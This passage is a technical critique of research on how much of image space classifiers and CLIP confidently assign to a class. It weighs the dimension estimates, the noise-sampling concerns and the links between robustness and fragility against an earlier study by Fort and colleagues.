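Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign vastly more images to a class than people would. They call this difference exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. A region that fills almost the whole space should be close to every image, including photographs of other classes.

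They work this out for a simplified region shaped like an ellipsoid. Its average squared distance from a random CIFAR-10-sized image is about 500 when the region has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072, or about 22 and 7 as ordinary distances. But a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of only 1.7, so the simplified model shows the direction of the effect but doesn't explain why imperceptible changes are enough.

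Their main test compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of differing robustness. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds that were farther from random images. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Samples from most manifolds looked like noise, but in the most robust networks, samples from a few classes were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the participation ratios for those three classes were 140, 133 and 80.

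CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the researchers sampled images that scored at least 0.6 for their match with a caption, where 1 is a perfect match. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 with a simple caption, and white noise scores about 0.25. The manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" had almost as many dimensions as the entire image space, and its dimension was statistically indistinguishable from that of the manifold for the meaningless caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg".

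The gibberish result makes it unlikely that the high dimension has much to do with what CLIP learned about bedrooms. It could be a general property of the network or a result of the researchers' sampling method.

### Does starting from noise inflate the dimension?

Pure noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio for CIFAR-10-sized images is 3,072. With the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used, the estimate would be about 3,063, or about 131,000 for ImageNet-sized noise. They measured about 3,060 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and over 130,000 for a standard ImageNet network. By this measure, the sampled images are almost the same as the noise they started from.

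High dimension and short distance may be correlated because both measure how sensitive the network is. If a slight change to almost any image makes a standard network confident, the program would stop after a tiny movement, and the samples would keep nearly all the variation of the original noise. With a robust network, the program would have to change the image much more, which would replace noise with patterns that many samples share and so lower the dimension.

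Salvatore and colleagues repeated the sampling from photographs of other classes and found similar but slightly shorter distances. This supports their claims about distance, but they didn't report the dimension of those samples.

An earlier method, described in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), did start from photographs. A program changed a training image from another class, but only along a few randomly chosen directions. In 3,072 dimensions, a random flat slice generally meets a flat 3,000-dimensional region if the slice has at least 72 dimensions. So the fewer directions the program needs to reach the target class, the higher the dimension of that class's region. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimates were all above 3,000. Noise is therefore not the only reason for the high figures, although this method also measures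 how easy it is to reach a class and doesn't limit how far the image may move.

The comparison with people is uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues search all possible images for the networks but use only natural photographs for people. People would also recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours and under heavy noise, so the set of all images that people call cats must be larger than a sample of cat photographs. It surely still excludes most of the noise that a standard network labels "cat".

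### Which way does the cause run?

But Fort and colleagues also found that networks whose class regions had *more* dimensions coped better with random noise and 15 kinds of visible corruption. The dimension rose as the training set grew from 250 to 50,000 images, and fell when the labels were random. The two studies' results don't strictly conflict, because corruptions aren't attacks and the studies measure dimension differently. Still, a low dimension can't be a general sign of a more reliable network.

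In the 2026 figures, one adversarially trained network had 43% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for the standard one, yet its participation ratio for frogs was 3,016. A network can evidently become much more robust while the manifold for at least one class still fills nearly the whole space. The confidence threshold of 0.9 also complicates the comparison. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident in ordinary test images, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident. A robust network therefore needs unusually strong evidence to reach the threshold, which may lower its measured dimension.

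Non-robust features could explain why the whole manifold shrinks in robust networks, although Salvatore and colleagues argue that they can't. If adversarial training stops a network from using thousands of faint patterns, an attacker has fewer ways to reach each class, and the sampled region should shrink. Training on more images could have a similar effect when the training also penalises sensitivity to small changes. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that generated training images help by bringing the network's manifold closer to real photographs. Their account is therefore compatible with both the data and the feature explanations.

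Nobody trained any of the 18 networks to lower the dimension directly, so the correlation can't show that a high dimension causes fragility. To find out, someone would have to reduce the dimension without training on attacked images and then attack the network. If the network became robust, Salvatore and colleagues would have identified a cause of fragility that could be changed directly. If it didn't, the dimension would be a measure of fragility.
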